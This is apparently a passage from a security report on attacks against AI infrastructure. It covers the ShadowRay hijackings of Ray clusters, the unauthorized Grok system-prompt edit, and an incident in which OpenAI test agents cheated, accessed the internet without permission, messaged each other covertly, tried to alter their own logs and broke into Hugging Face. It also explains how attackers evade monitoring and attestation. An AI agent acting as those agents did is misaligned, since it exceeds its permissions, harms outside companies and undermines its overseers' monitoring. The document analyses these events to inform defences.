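Some of the 2026 cases had more serious purposes. According to TechRadar, one intruder in Google's report installed a backdoor that queried a language model on how to carry out instructions on the infected machine. Two of the companies hacked in October, OpenCode and CommandCode, attributed the break-ins to attempts at distillation. If they are right, heavy traffic would itself be a danger, because the buyer would be collecting answers to train a rival model.

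State-backed spies may have more reason than ordinary criminals to avoid detection. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that ran AI models inside clouds it had already breached. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the group stole computing power, not access to a hosted model. According to Techzine, it did this to avoid the monitoring on commercial services. This is some evidence that monitoring deters careful attackers, at least as long as a downloadable model is good enough for the job.

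## Hijacked job schedulers: the attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is a popular open-source program for spreading AI work over many machines. From September 2023 or earlier, attackers sent their own jobs to other organizations' Ray clusters, which ran them. The attackers often needed only a network connection, unlike the thieves in the LLMjacking cases, who needed a working credential.

### What an orchestrator does with a job

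A frontier model is too large for the memory of one machine, so training or serving it takes a cluster of many machines. An orchestrator tracks which machines are free, gives each a share of the work and collects the results. A job is a program that someone submits for the cluster to run. Ray is an orchestrator maintained by the company Anyscale. Oligo Security, which studies attacks on running software, cites Anyscale in listing Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

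When a developer submits a job, Ray starts it on the cluster's machines with the cluster's permissions, so the job can read any file the cluster can, including any passwords stored in the cluster's settings. The job's requests look like the cluster's to the cloud provider. Bishop Fox (2023), a security firm, pointed out that Ray's machines on Amazon's cloud had full permissions over storage and virtual machines by default, so a stranger who submitted a job would get those permissions too.

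Ray's *Security* documentation says Ray will run a tuning experiment and a rootkit (software that hides an intruder) in the same way. Ray also doesn't isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, so the documentation recommends separate clusters for anyone who needs isolation.

### Was the missing login a flaw?

On August 28, 2023, Bishop Fox told Anyscale that Ray didn't require a login by default. Anyone who could reach its control page over the network could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and gain access to every machine in the cluster. Administrators could turn on an identity check, but even then they couldn't limit a user to read-only access.

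Anyscale responded in November with *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of five reported flaws, but said the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run the code people send it, so anyone who can reach the control page can run code. The security boundary is outside the cluster, and the owner has to keep untrusted machines from crossing it. Anyscale had avoided adding a login because it feared that users would rely on it and neglect network security. It promised to add one anyway, as a second layer of defense.

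This position is coherent, but it requires every user to read and follow the security documentation. Oligo Security found that Ray's official guide for one common type of deployment encouraged users to open the control page to all of a machine's network connections. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the interface for submitting jobs.

The dispute also made users less safe. Many security scanners skip a flaw that its vendor disputes, so a company could get a clean scan and still have an open cluster. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), the flaw's entry in a public database, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and was still marked "disputed" in October 2026. Ray got an optional login in November 2025, and a security company registered a new flaw because the login was off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, from the US government's vulnerability database, the company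 withdrew the entry in less than a week. The body that oversees such entries had asked it to, partly because the setting was not a flaw under the vendor's own security model.

### The first campaign

Oligo Security disclosed the first attacks, which it named ShadowRay, on March 26, 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. The oldest intrusion Oligo found in a cluster's records dated from September 5, 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE's catalog of known attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targets.

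The intruders mostly ran cryptocurrency miners, programs that use computing power to earn cryptocurrency. They also stole files of scrambled passwords and opened reverse shells, connections that let them run commands on the machines remotely. Oligo Security found readable credentials for databases, payment services and OpenAI accounts on the same machines. An intruder could have used the OpenAI credentials for LLMjacking, but the report doesn't show that anyone did.

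The number of servers the intruders took over is unclear. Oligo Security reported thousands of compromised servers and, elsewhere in the same report, hundreds of compromised clusters. Two days after the disclosure, *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024), from the internet-scanning company Censys, reported only 315 exposed Ray hosts. These numbers could all be right, because one exposed machine can control a whole cluster, and 300 clusters of ten machines each would make 3,000 compromised machines. But Oligo Security described the thousands of servers themselves as publicly exposed, which fits the scan only if Censys missed most of them or their owners closed off access very quickly.

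Anyscale called the affected clusters "misconfigured". In its 2024 response, the company released a tool to check whether a cluster was open to the internet, but warned that a clean result did not guarantee the cluster was closed. Clusters Anyscale hosted for customers already required a login.

### The November 2025 campaign

A second group exploited the same flaw on a larger scale. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report for Oligo Security published on November 18, describes the campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. The intruders used Ray's own scheduler to put their program on every machine in a cluster, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. Hijacked clusters then searched the internet for other open clusters.

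Mining was again the main activity. The group also stole database passwords and used some machines to flood websites with traffic. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the group's account on November 5, and the group moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked the group on November 17, but the group had a new account there within two hours.

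One server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, datasets and AI models. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the intruders could have stolen models from the machines. A short summary by Wiz lists models among the things they took, but the original investigation is better evidence and doesn't document the theft of any model.

The figure usually quoted from this campaign, 230,000, is the approximate number of Ray servers exposed to the internet, not the number of victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised, and that some were honeypots.

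### The flaw reported in August 2026

On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Ray and gave federal agencies three days to patch it. Anyscale had released a fix in version 2.52.0 about nine months earlier. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA published no details of the attacks, so the number of victims and what the intruders ran on the victims' machines are not public.

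This flaw is relevant to the earlier dispute because it let outsiders get around the network boundary. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that if a developer running Ray visited a malicious website, or a page with a malicious advertisement, the page could use the developer's browser to send commands to Ray. Those commands would come from a trusted machine. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), attributes the flaw to a "longstanding decision" by Ray's developers not to require a login. That seems fair, since a firewall is a weak substitute for a login if any browser behind it can relay an outsider's commands.

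| Report | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security, March 2024 | Thousands of servers, hundreds of clusters | Reported as compromised |
| Censys, March 2024 | 315 hosts | Exposed, with no check for compromise |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 | More than 230,000 servers | Exposed, including honeypots |
| CISA, August 2026 | None published | Attacks confirmed, victims not counted |

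Anyscale has since made Ray require a secret token by default. According to Ray's late-2026 documentation, this applies to single-machine clusters from version 2.59 and to all clusters from version 2.61, though owners can turn it off. The requirement would have stopped most of the intruders in the first two campaigns, who had no credentials. But every user of a cluster has the same token, and it doesn't expire. Someone who steals it can submit any job, and the cluster's owner can't tell from the token whose copy was used.

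### Gateways and what the intruders wanted

Intruders have attacked serving stacks too. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft investigation, describes break-ins through LiteLLM, a gateway that passes programs' requests to models from many providers. The intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. In September, CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and the orchestrator Kestra to its list of flaws under attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). A gateway usually stores keys to the models behind it, so a break-in could lead to the same kind of misuse as a stolen API key. An intruder might also be able to read or change other users' prompts.

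The attackers in the Ray campaigns mainly wanted computing power. No report describes an intruder using a hijacked cluster to send forbidden requests to a frontier model, and none describes a hijacked cluster that held hardware-locked weights. The closest case is a compromised cluster on which Oligo Security saw a model answering a user's question. An intruder could have altered the question or the answer, but there is no evidence that one did. The campaigns are relevant to locked weights because they show how easily an outsider can get a cluster to run a program of their choice.

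### Two clusters with locked weights

Suppose two developers run locked models on clusters like these, inside trusted execution environments. The first developer's attestation covers only the base software: the operating system, the orchestrator and the program that loads the weights. The cluster starts at 9:00, reports an approved measurement and receives the key. A researcher submits a job at 9:10, an intruder submits another at 9:20, and the orchestrator accepts both. Neither job changes the measurement, because it covers only the software that started at 9:00.

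If this orchestrator isolates jobs as little as Ray does, the intruder's job may be able to use the decrypted weights directly. It could run the model without the filter that normally blocks dangerous requests, or attach an adapter. It might even copy the weights out, in which case the lock would have failed at its main purpose, preventing theft, even though every attestation was correct.

The second developer requires a reviewer to approve each job. The reviewer signs a hash of the complete program, and the orchestrator starts the job in a new trusted execution environment of its own. The hardware includes the job's hash in the attestation. Let $h(j)$ be the hash the hardware reports for job $j$, and let $\sigma$ be the reviewer's signature. The key-release rule from the first section gains a third condition:

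$$\text{release the key to } j \iff \text{valid}(s), \quad m \in A \ \text{ and } \ \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } h(j)$$

The signature proves that somebody approved a program, and the measurement proves that the same program started. The key service needs the measurement because an intruder could otherwise show it an approved program and start a different one. It also needs the signature because the measurement identifies the program that started but doesn't show whether anyone approved it.

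| What the intruder tries | Only base software measured | Every job signed and measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mine cryptocurrency | Works | Works, unless the orchestrator also refuses unsigned jobs |
| Run the model without its filter | Works | Fails, because the job gets no key |
| Read or alter another job | Works if the jobs share an environment | Fails, if the isolation holds |
| Send a forbidden prompt to the approved server | Works | Works |
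| Run an approved program on a file of forbidden prompts | Works | Works |

The first row shows a weakness in the second design. Most of the real intruders were mining, and withholding the key doesn't stop a miner because it doesn't need the weights. The developer would also have to make the orchestrator reject unsigned jobs, which would protect the computing power as well as the model.

The last two rows assume that the intruder has a working login or has found a way around it. For example, an approved program might read a file of prompts and save the model's answers. After the reviewer signs it once, an employee can run it on 40 questions about chemistry homework, and an intruder can run it on 40 questions about attacking a power company. Because the program is the same, $h(j)$ is the same for both runs, and the key service releases the key each time.

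The developer could include the prompt file in the hash, as with the contractor's 500 test prompts, but for a chat service, a reviewer would have to sign every message before the model answered it. A filter or a human can review prompts that way without any special hardware.

Some inputs can also contain programs. Ray passes data between machines in a Python format that can include code, and the receiving machine may run that code when it unpacks the data. If an approved job accepts files in this format from users, an intruder can bring in a new program as input without changing the job's measurement. The second developer would have to limit jobs to formats that can't contain code.

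Reviewing jobs also takes time. A research team might submit 300 slightly different jobs a day, and every edit changes the hash, so each job would need its own review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 50 hours of work a day, and tired reviewers would probably start signing without reading. Reviewing only the jobs that need the key to a dangerous model would be more realistic.

### What traces remained, and who could change them

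Investigators learned a lot from Ray's job history, which stored the intruders' commands and the resulting output. According to Lumelsky and Elbaz, the intruders also used the error messages in the history to work out why their programs had failed, then submitted corrected ones. They could have erased entries too, since anyone able to submit a job could delete one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes a later flaw that let even a malicious web page delete jobs. A suspicious job in the history is therefore good evidence of an intrusion, but investigators can't rule out an intrusion just because they find no such job.

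Processor load was less reliable because the intruders in 2025 kept their programs below full capacity to avoid a noticeable slowdown. On one cluster, Ray's control page showed the graphics chips as idle while a hidden miner filled 23.9 gigabytes of their memory. Comparing the chips' reported load with their memory use would have exposed the miner. But an intruder with full control of a machine can falsify anything it reports about itself, so a power meter or the cloud provider's own measurements would be better evidence.

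The miners' network traffic left traces that the intruders couldn't easily remove. The miners had to contact mining pools, which are services that combine many miners' work and share out the earnings. The intruders encrypted these connections to look like ordinary web traffic, but the cloud provider or a firewall outside the cluster could still record their destinations. Some pools also publish rankings. One attacker in the first campaign ranked 148th of 3,216 miners in a pool, and the group behind the second campaign reached first place in a smaller pool.

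Someone misusing a locked model would leave fewer of these traces. The graphics chips would be doing work their owner expects, and the intruder would not need to contact a mining pool. Forty answers about attacking a power company would fit in a file smaller than a photograph. The main evidence would be the job history and the record of prompts, and on clusters like these the intruder might be able to delete both. The owner could prevent this by sending each record, as the job starts, to a separate machine that lets the cluster add entries but not change or delete them.

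## Misuse from inside: the altered Grok prompt and OpenAI's test agents

The intruders in the Ray campaigns had to find a cluster that somebody had left open, but a developer's own employees already have access to its models, and some can change the instructions and settings that control the models' behavior. In May 2025 someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it began to mention a supposed genocide in its answers. In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of the test environment and broke into another company's servers.

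### How one instruction changed Grok's answers

A chatbot's operator usually puts a system prompt in front of every user's message, with general instructions about, for example, tone or subjects to avoid. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that answers questions on the social network X. xAI called the change unauthorized in a statement that Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reproduces in part. According to the statement, as IT-Online quotes it, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

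Gizmodo reported that Grok was replying to innocuous questions by bringing up the claim that a "white genocide" is taking place in South Africa. The replies were public, so anyone on X could see that something was wrong. xAI explained the next night what had happened, but named nobody. Some of Grok's replies described an order to accept the claim as real, but they are weak evidence that the order existed because models often invent such details.

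With a system prompt $u$, the model's output $f_w(x)$ from the first section becomes $f_w(u, x)$. Whoever replaced $u$ could influence every answer without changing the weights or controlling what users asked. The change needed no training or extra computing power. It also reached everyone who used the bot, whereas someone with a stolen API key gets answers only to their own questions.

xAI already had a review process for such changes. BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* blames an employee and reports that the change somehow skipped the review. xAI promised more checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review, constant monitoring of Grok's answers, and publication of its system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI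 didn't say what happened to the staff involved. As The Decoder (2025) points out, xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February. Two such changes in about three months suggest that the review was a rule employees were supposed to follow, and that no software enforced it.

No public account explains how xAI stored Grok's weights. If they were hardware-locked, the lock could have blocked the altered system prompt only if the hardware's measurement included the prompt. Operators often keep the prompt outside the measured software so that they can edit it without restarting anything. In that case, the attestation would have been the same before and after 3:15. If the measurement had included the prompt, a server starting with the new text would have received no key until someone added its measurement to the approved list.

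Measuring the prompt would also make its publication more useful. The public can read the text on GitHub but can't tell whether Grok is using it. If xAI published attestations that contained a hash of the prompt, anyone could hash the GitHub text and compare the hashes.

### An authorized test that exceeded its limits

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an authorized test. OpenAI staff had started the test on OpenAI's machines, and nobody had stolen a credential for the models or taken over an endpoint. No person told the models to attack Hugging Face. The case belongs with insider misuse because the models, much like a trusted employee, had approved access, few restrictions and little supervision.

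The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can break into software. OpenAI ran its models as agents, programs that work through a task on their own using tools. It turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, since they would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with each other were among those 198.

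OpenAI found in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The report details the stolen credentials and data but describes no theft of model weights. A hardware lock would have released the key for this test as it would for any other.

### Seven weeks of warnings

OpenAI's records make it possible to compare what its staff saw with what they did.

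| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | No response recorded in the report |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | An alert after an outage, then signs that agents had taken over an internal server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
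| July 16–17 | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The agents first got secret data out of Hugging Face's servers on July 11, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the first sighting. The June responders knew that agents were exchanging messages and using an internal server to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let the test continue. Perhaps they were reassured that the activity came from a hacking test, which is supposed to produce signs of hacking.

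According to OpenAI, a team had seen the agents' message board in May and responders had seen it in June, but the leaders responsible for the response to the July 5 outage weren't aware of it or of what the agents' communication meant. They fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests resume. Within about a day, the agents found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI learned of its own role partly by luck. On July 20 its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same event. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that by then a week had passed since the worst of the attack.

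Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their inquiry, which covered June 26 to July 13. Forlini reports that the researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages.

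Some agents tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use, which supports the earlier advice to keep records where monitored programs can't edit them. But the separation wasn't complete, because on July 19 the agents read 956 stored secrets, which, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

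OpenAI had tools to monitor the transcripts as they came in. It already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. A monitor that only read the transcripts wouldn't have hidden what the models could do, as the filters would have.

### How quickly someone has to act

At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one place to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours, so someone who checked the logs every morning could have missed the whole escalation.

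Even the response on July 19 was slow by that standard. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. By then the agents had already read the 956 secrets, at 14:43. If responders had paused everything half an hour after the alert, the pause would have come more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knowing that the activity came from one of OpenAI's own tests wouldn't be enough to let it continue. In June, staff evidently felt they needed a reason to stop the test. If the June 27 alert had counted as severe under the new rule, they would have had to pause, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

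OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is probably somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI made the monitors better at spotting this kind of behavior after studying the incident. The company already had an alert two weeks before the breach, and another would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, so the 30-minute rule is probably the more important of the two changes.

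OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have", which seems more accurate.

A hardware lock might have helped with the cleanup. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with this family of models by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version that was still in use. If each saved version had its own key, the key service's log would have listed every server that had requested a key.

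### Why access from inside is more dangerous

Companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which they train to comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies accept the risk because the users are employees and because an unrestricted model is more useful for research. An employee with a helpful-only model can get help with an attack just by asking, while a customer would first have to get around the safeguards.

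After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. The Grok case showed that a few lines of text can make a model's behavior worse, and OpenAI's result suggests that the right text and software can make it much better. Employees who can remove that text and software have a lot of power over the model. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much the wording contributed.

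Insiders also get stronger models, and get them earlier. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

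Internal systems also have much wider permissions than a customer's chatbot. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal system may be able to read the company's code, run programs on its servers and start new training runs, and some employees can rewrite its system prompt. There may also be no one outside the company to notice if something goes wrong. Grok's strange answers were public within hours, but if someone had made the same change to a model that only xAI's engineers used, the public might never have heard of it.

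### What companies would tell regulators about insiders

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats. None of these specifies exactly what a report should contain, so Delaney and colleagues propose a standard. They separate models that misbehave on their own, as OpenAI's did, from employees or contractors who misuse, steal or alter a model, and ask about means, motive and opportunity for each.

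For insiders, the means are what the model adds to a person's ability to do harm. A developer would report how much more its internal model helps with threats such as biological or computer attacks than public models do, and how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards. Motive covers how the developer vets its staff, its records of security violations, and statistics from its insider-risk program. Opportunity covers how many people have each level of access, what the developer logs and monitors, and how it prevents misuse.

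Such a report might have exposed xAI's weakness in advance. Evidently at least one employee could change Grok's prompt without a second person's approval, and no employee should have been able to.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send the insider section to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description of the defenses could help a malicious insider get around them. That is a good reason to hide what sets off an alarm or which systems nobody monitors, but a weaker reason to hide how many people have access, since employees can often find that out and the total wouldn't help them much. Publishing the number would let outsiders see whether one company gives 50 people access to a dangerous model while another gives it to 5,000.

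Keeping the annex secret also makes it harder to check. Kwon and Casper note that both state laws give regulators summaries rather than the underlying test data, and neither provides for independent verification. A regulator would learn how many people can edit a prompt only if the company counted correctly and reported the number honestly. Periodic reports are also too slow to stop an attack. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the agents needed only 13 hours.

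### Two-person approval, separated duties and monitoring

Under two-person approval, an action takes effect only after a second person has agreed to it. For system prompts, a server could enforce this with signatures. Let $R$ be the set of people allowed to approve prompts and $h(u)$ the hash of a proposed prompt $u$. The server then follows the rule

$$\text{use } u \iff h(u) \text{ has valid signatures from } a, b \in R \ \text{ with } \ a \neq b$$

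A lone employee at 3:15 in the morning could provide only one signature. The hardware lock helps because the key service can refuse the key to any server whose software skips this check. But changes to the approved list also need two signatures. Otherwise, a single administrator could approve a server that accepts unsigned prompts.

If a prompt change needs two signatures and authors choose their own reviewers, two people working together can get any change through. Suppose instead that 20 people may approve prompts and the software picks one of the other 19 at random. It would pick the accomplice about 5 percent of the time, and otherwise an honest colleague would see the change. The pair could keep resubmitting it, but each failure would probably show the text to another honest person. Requiring three signatures would stop the pair completely, but every harmless edit would then take up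 a third person's time.

Separating duties means giving different people different powers. An engineer who writes prompts might have no way to install them, and a researcher who runs dangerous tests might have no control over the logs. A lone insider could still misuse the model but couldn't erase the evidence. Two insiders working together could do both if one ran the tests and the other controlled the logs, so it makes sense to put the two jobs in different teams with different managers.

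These controls work best for rare, important actions, such as changing a prompt or releasing a key. They don't work well for ordinary use of a model, because nobody can approve every question a researcher asks. A second person can approve access to a helpful-only model for one project, much as an operator could limit a vendor's contractor to a defined task. After that, the company has to rely on monitoring.

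Monitoring insiders is difficult because forbidden work can look like their job. For example, a researcher who runs hacking tests could replace the practice target with a real company. The log would contain hacking either way. The target's address would reveal the switch, but someone would have to check it. The responders on June 27 traced a suspicious alert to an approved hacking test and let the test continue, and a dishonest researcher would be counting on colleagues to do the same.

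Two-person approval can also do harm if it slows an emergency response. One person should be able to stop a test, but restarting it should require two people, including someone who doesn't work on the test. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

| Who misuses the model | Two-person approval | Separated duties | Monitoring by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
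| A lone insider | Stops prompt changes, but not misuse during approved work | Protects the logs | Can work, often after some harm |
| A colluding pair | Fails if both can approve, unless reviewers are random or there are three | Protects the logs unless the pair has both jobs | Can work if neither controls it |
| The leadership | Fails | Fails, because leaders can reassign the jobs | May detect it, but the alert goes to people who answer to them |

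### When the leadership approves the misuse

A company's leaders can appoint the approvers, change the rules and dismiss people who object. They may not need to bypass any controls, because the controls exist to carry out their decisions. The main public evidence that nobody in charge had approved the change to Grok's prompt is xAI's own statement. Outsiders would see the same thing if a company authorized a change and later disowned it.

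Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's leaders approved the attack on Hugging Face, but the company's recent history shows how warnings can fail even after they reach leaders. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), staff had been raising security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

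Outside investigators only partly solve this problem if the company decides what they see. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's request and on its premises, and OpenAI could redact their findings, though they state that they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on its investigation. Forlini (2026) gives both sides in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact and said OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason, though only verbally. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The three also wrote that current employees were now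 afraid to speak up, and auditors depend on employees who will talk to them.

Government investigators depend less on the company's goodwill. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Whistleblower protections would also help, and Kwon and Casper note that SB 53 includes them but the RAISE Act does not.

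A hardware lock could limit the company's leadership if somebody outside the company controlled the approved list. Executives would then need outside approval to install a server without logging or filters. They could still order employees to send harmful requests that the approved server accepts. The company also trained the model, so it might have kept an unencrypted copy from before the weights were locked.

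## Fine-tuning a locked model where it runs: AFTUNE and the limits of audit

Whoever changed Grok's system prompt gave the model new instructions but did not change its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behavior can persist whatever the prompt says. A hardware lock doesn't stop fine-tuning if the training runs on the approved chips, where the weights are already decrypted.

### Full fine-tuning and adapters

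In full fine-tuning, a training program can adjust every weight in the model. It runs some examples through the model, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process with more examples. The program needs the weights in the chips' memory, but the person who supplied the examples never has to see the weights.

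An adapter leaves the original weights fixed. In LoRA, a common method, the program trains two small matrices for each large matrix of weights it wants to modify. If $W$ is the original matrix and $U$ and $V$ are the small ones, the model then uses

$$W' = W + UV$$

Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million weights. If $U$ has 64 columns and $V$ has 64 rows, together they have about 1 million weights, 1.6 percent as many as $W$. An operator can therefore keep one copy of the base model and attach a different adapter for each customer. An adapter does little without its base model, so it has to be trained and used where the base model runs.

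Commercial services already work this way. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of at least ten examples and gets back the name of a new model, which the customer can query like any other. Microsoft tells customers of one of its services that a fine-tuned model "can't be downloaded". By 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI.

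That service is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used it could no longer start as of May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will be unable to create new jobs as of January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The closure removes one route for outsiders, but a developer's own staff must still be able to train its models.

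Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data is harmless, according to earlier studies that *GradShield* (2026) reviews.

### A small share of a day's computing

Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token of text. Two of the six are a multiplication and an addition as the text passes forward through the model. The other four go into working backward to find out how each weight should change. For a model with 70 billion weights and a training file of 10 million tokens, roughly 80 novels, the total is

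$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{7} = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \ \text{operations}$$

If one chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the job takes

$$\frac{4.2 \times 10^{18}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 10{,}500 \ \text{seconds} \approx 2.9 \ \text{hours}$$

A cluster of 1,000 such chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day, so the job uses 0.012 percent of a day's capacity. A single chip wouldn't have enough memory for the job, but 32 chips would finish it in about five and a half minutes, using the same share of capacity. Training an adapter takes even less compute because the program can skip calculating changes to the frozen weights.

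An account of the cluster's total computing would almost certainly miss this job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip that would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. A developer could add up the receipts and show that they account for the data center's whole capacity, to prove that it had not trained any model above an agreed limit. This is a good way to rule out a huge training run, which is too big to hide in the computing that the receipts leave out. But a limit of $10^{25}$ operations, for example, is more than two million times the size of the fine-tuning job.

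An account accurate to within 1 percent can also leave 240 chip-hours a day unexplained, enough for 82 jobs like this one. Or a dishonest operator could report the work as ordinary use of the model. Answering a prompt takes about two operations per weight per token, so the job would add as much to the total as 30 million tokens of chat. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts could include hashes of the training data. This would help, but somebody would then have to examine individual jobs as well as the total.

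### What AFTUNE commits to and recomputes

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that examines one fine-tuning job at a time. AFTUNE is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they can't see. The provider might skip some of the training, start from a cheaper model, or plant a backdoor, hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

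Before anyone signs a contract, the provider publishes a hash of the base model. The customer chooses the training data and settings and computes a hash of the data. Because of these hashes, the provider can't later change the model or the data without the customer noticing.

The provider then trains the model on ordinary AI chips and divides the work into a grid of layers and training steps. Layers are the stages that the input passes through in order, and each training step updates the weights after a batch of examples. In the default setup, one block of the grid covers four layers and eight steps. The provider saves the numbers passing between layers in both directions at the edges of each block, along with the weights before and after. It keeps this data but sends the customer hashes of it, which commit the provider to a single record of the training.

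The customer chooses which blocks to check only after this step. For each chosen block, a trusted execution environment on the provider's side loads the saved data, confirms that it matches the hashes, and repeats the calculation. It then compares the results, allowing small differences because different chips round numbers differently. The environment holds only one block at a time, so 16 gigabytes of protected memory was enough in the tests. The customer learns whether each block passed but nothing about the weights.

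The hashes are useful even though the provider under suspicion computed them, because each block's inputs are its neighbors' outputs, and the chain of blocks leads back to the published base model and the customer's own data. If the provider falsified the calculation in one block, anyone who checked that block would find a mismatch.

The auditor has to review the provider's training code as well as rerun it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that "training" code might overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance, and an exact recomputation would then reproduce the fraud.

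### Overhead and detection

Jin and colleagues measured the overhead on 2,048 training examples with two openly available language models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 14 billion.

| Job | Training time alone | With AFTUNE | Overhead | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
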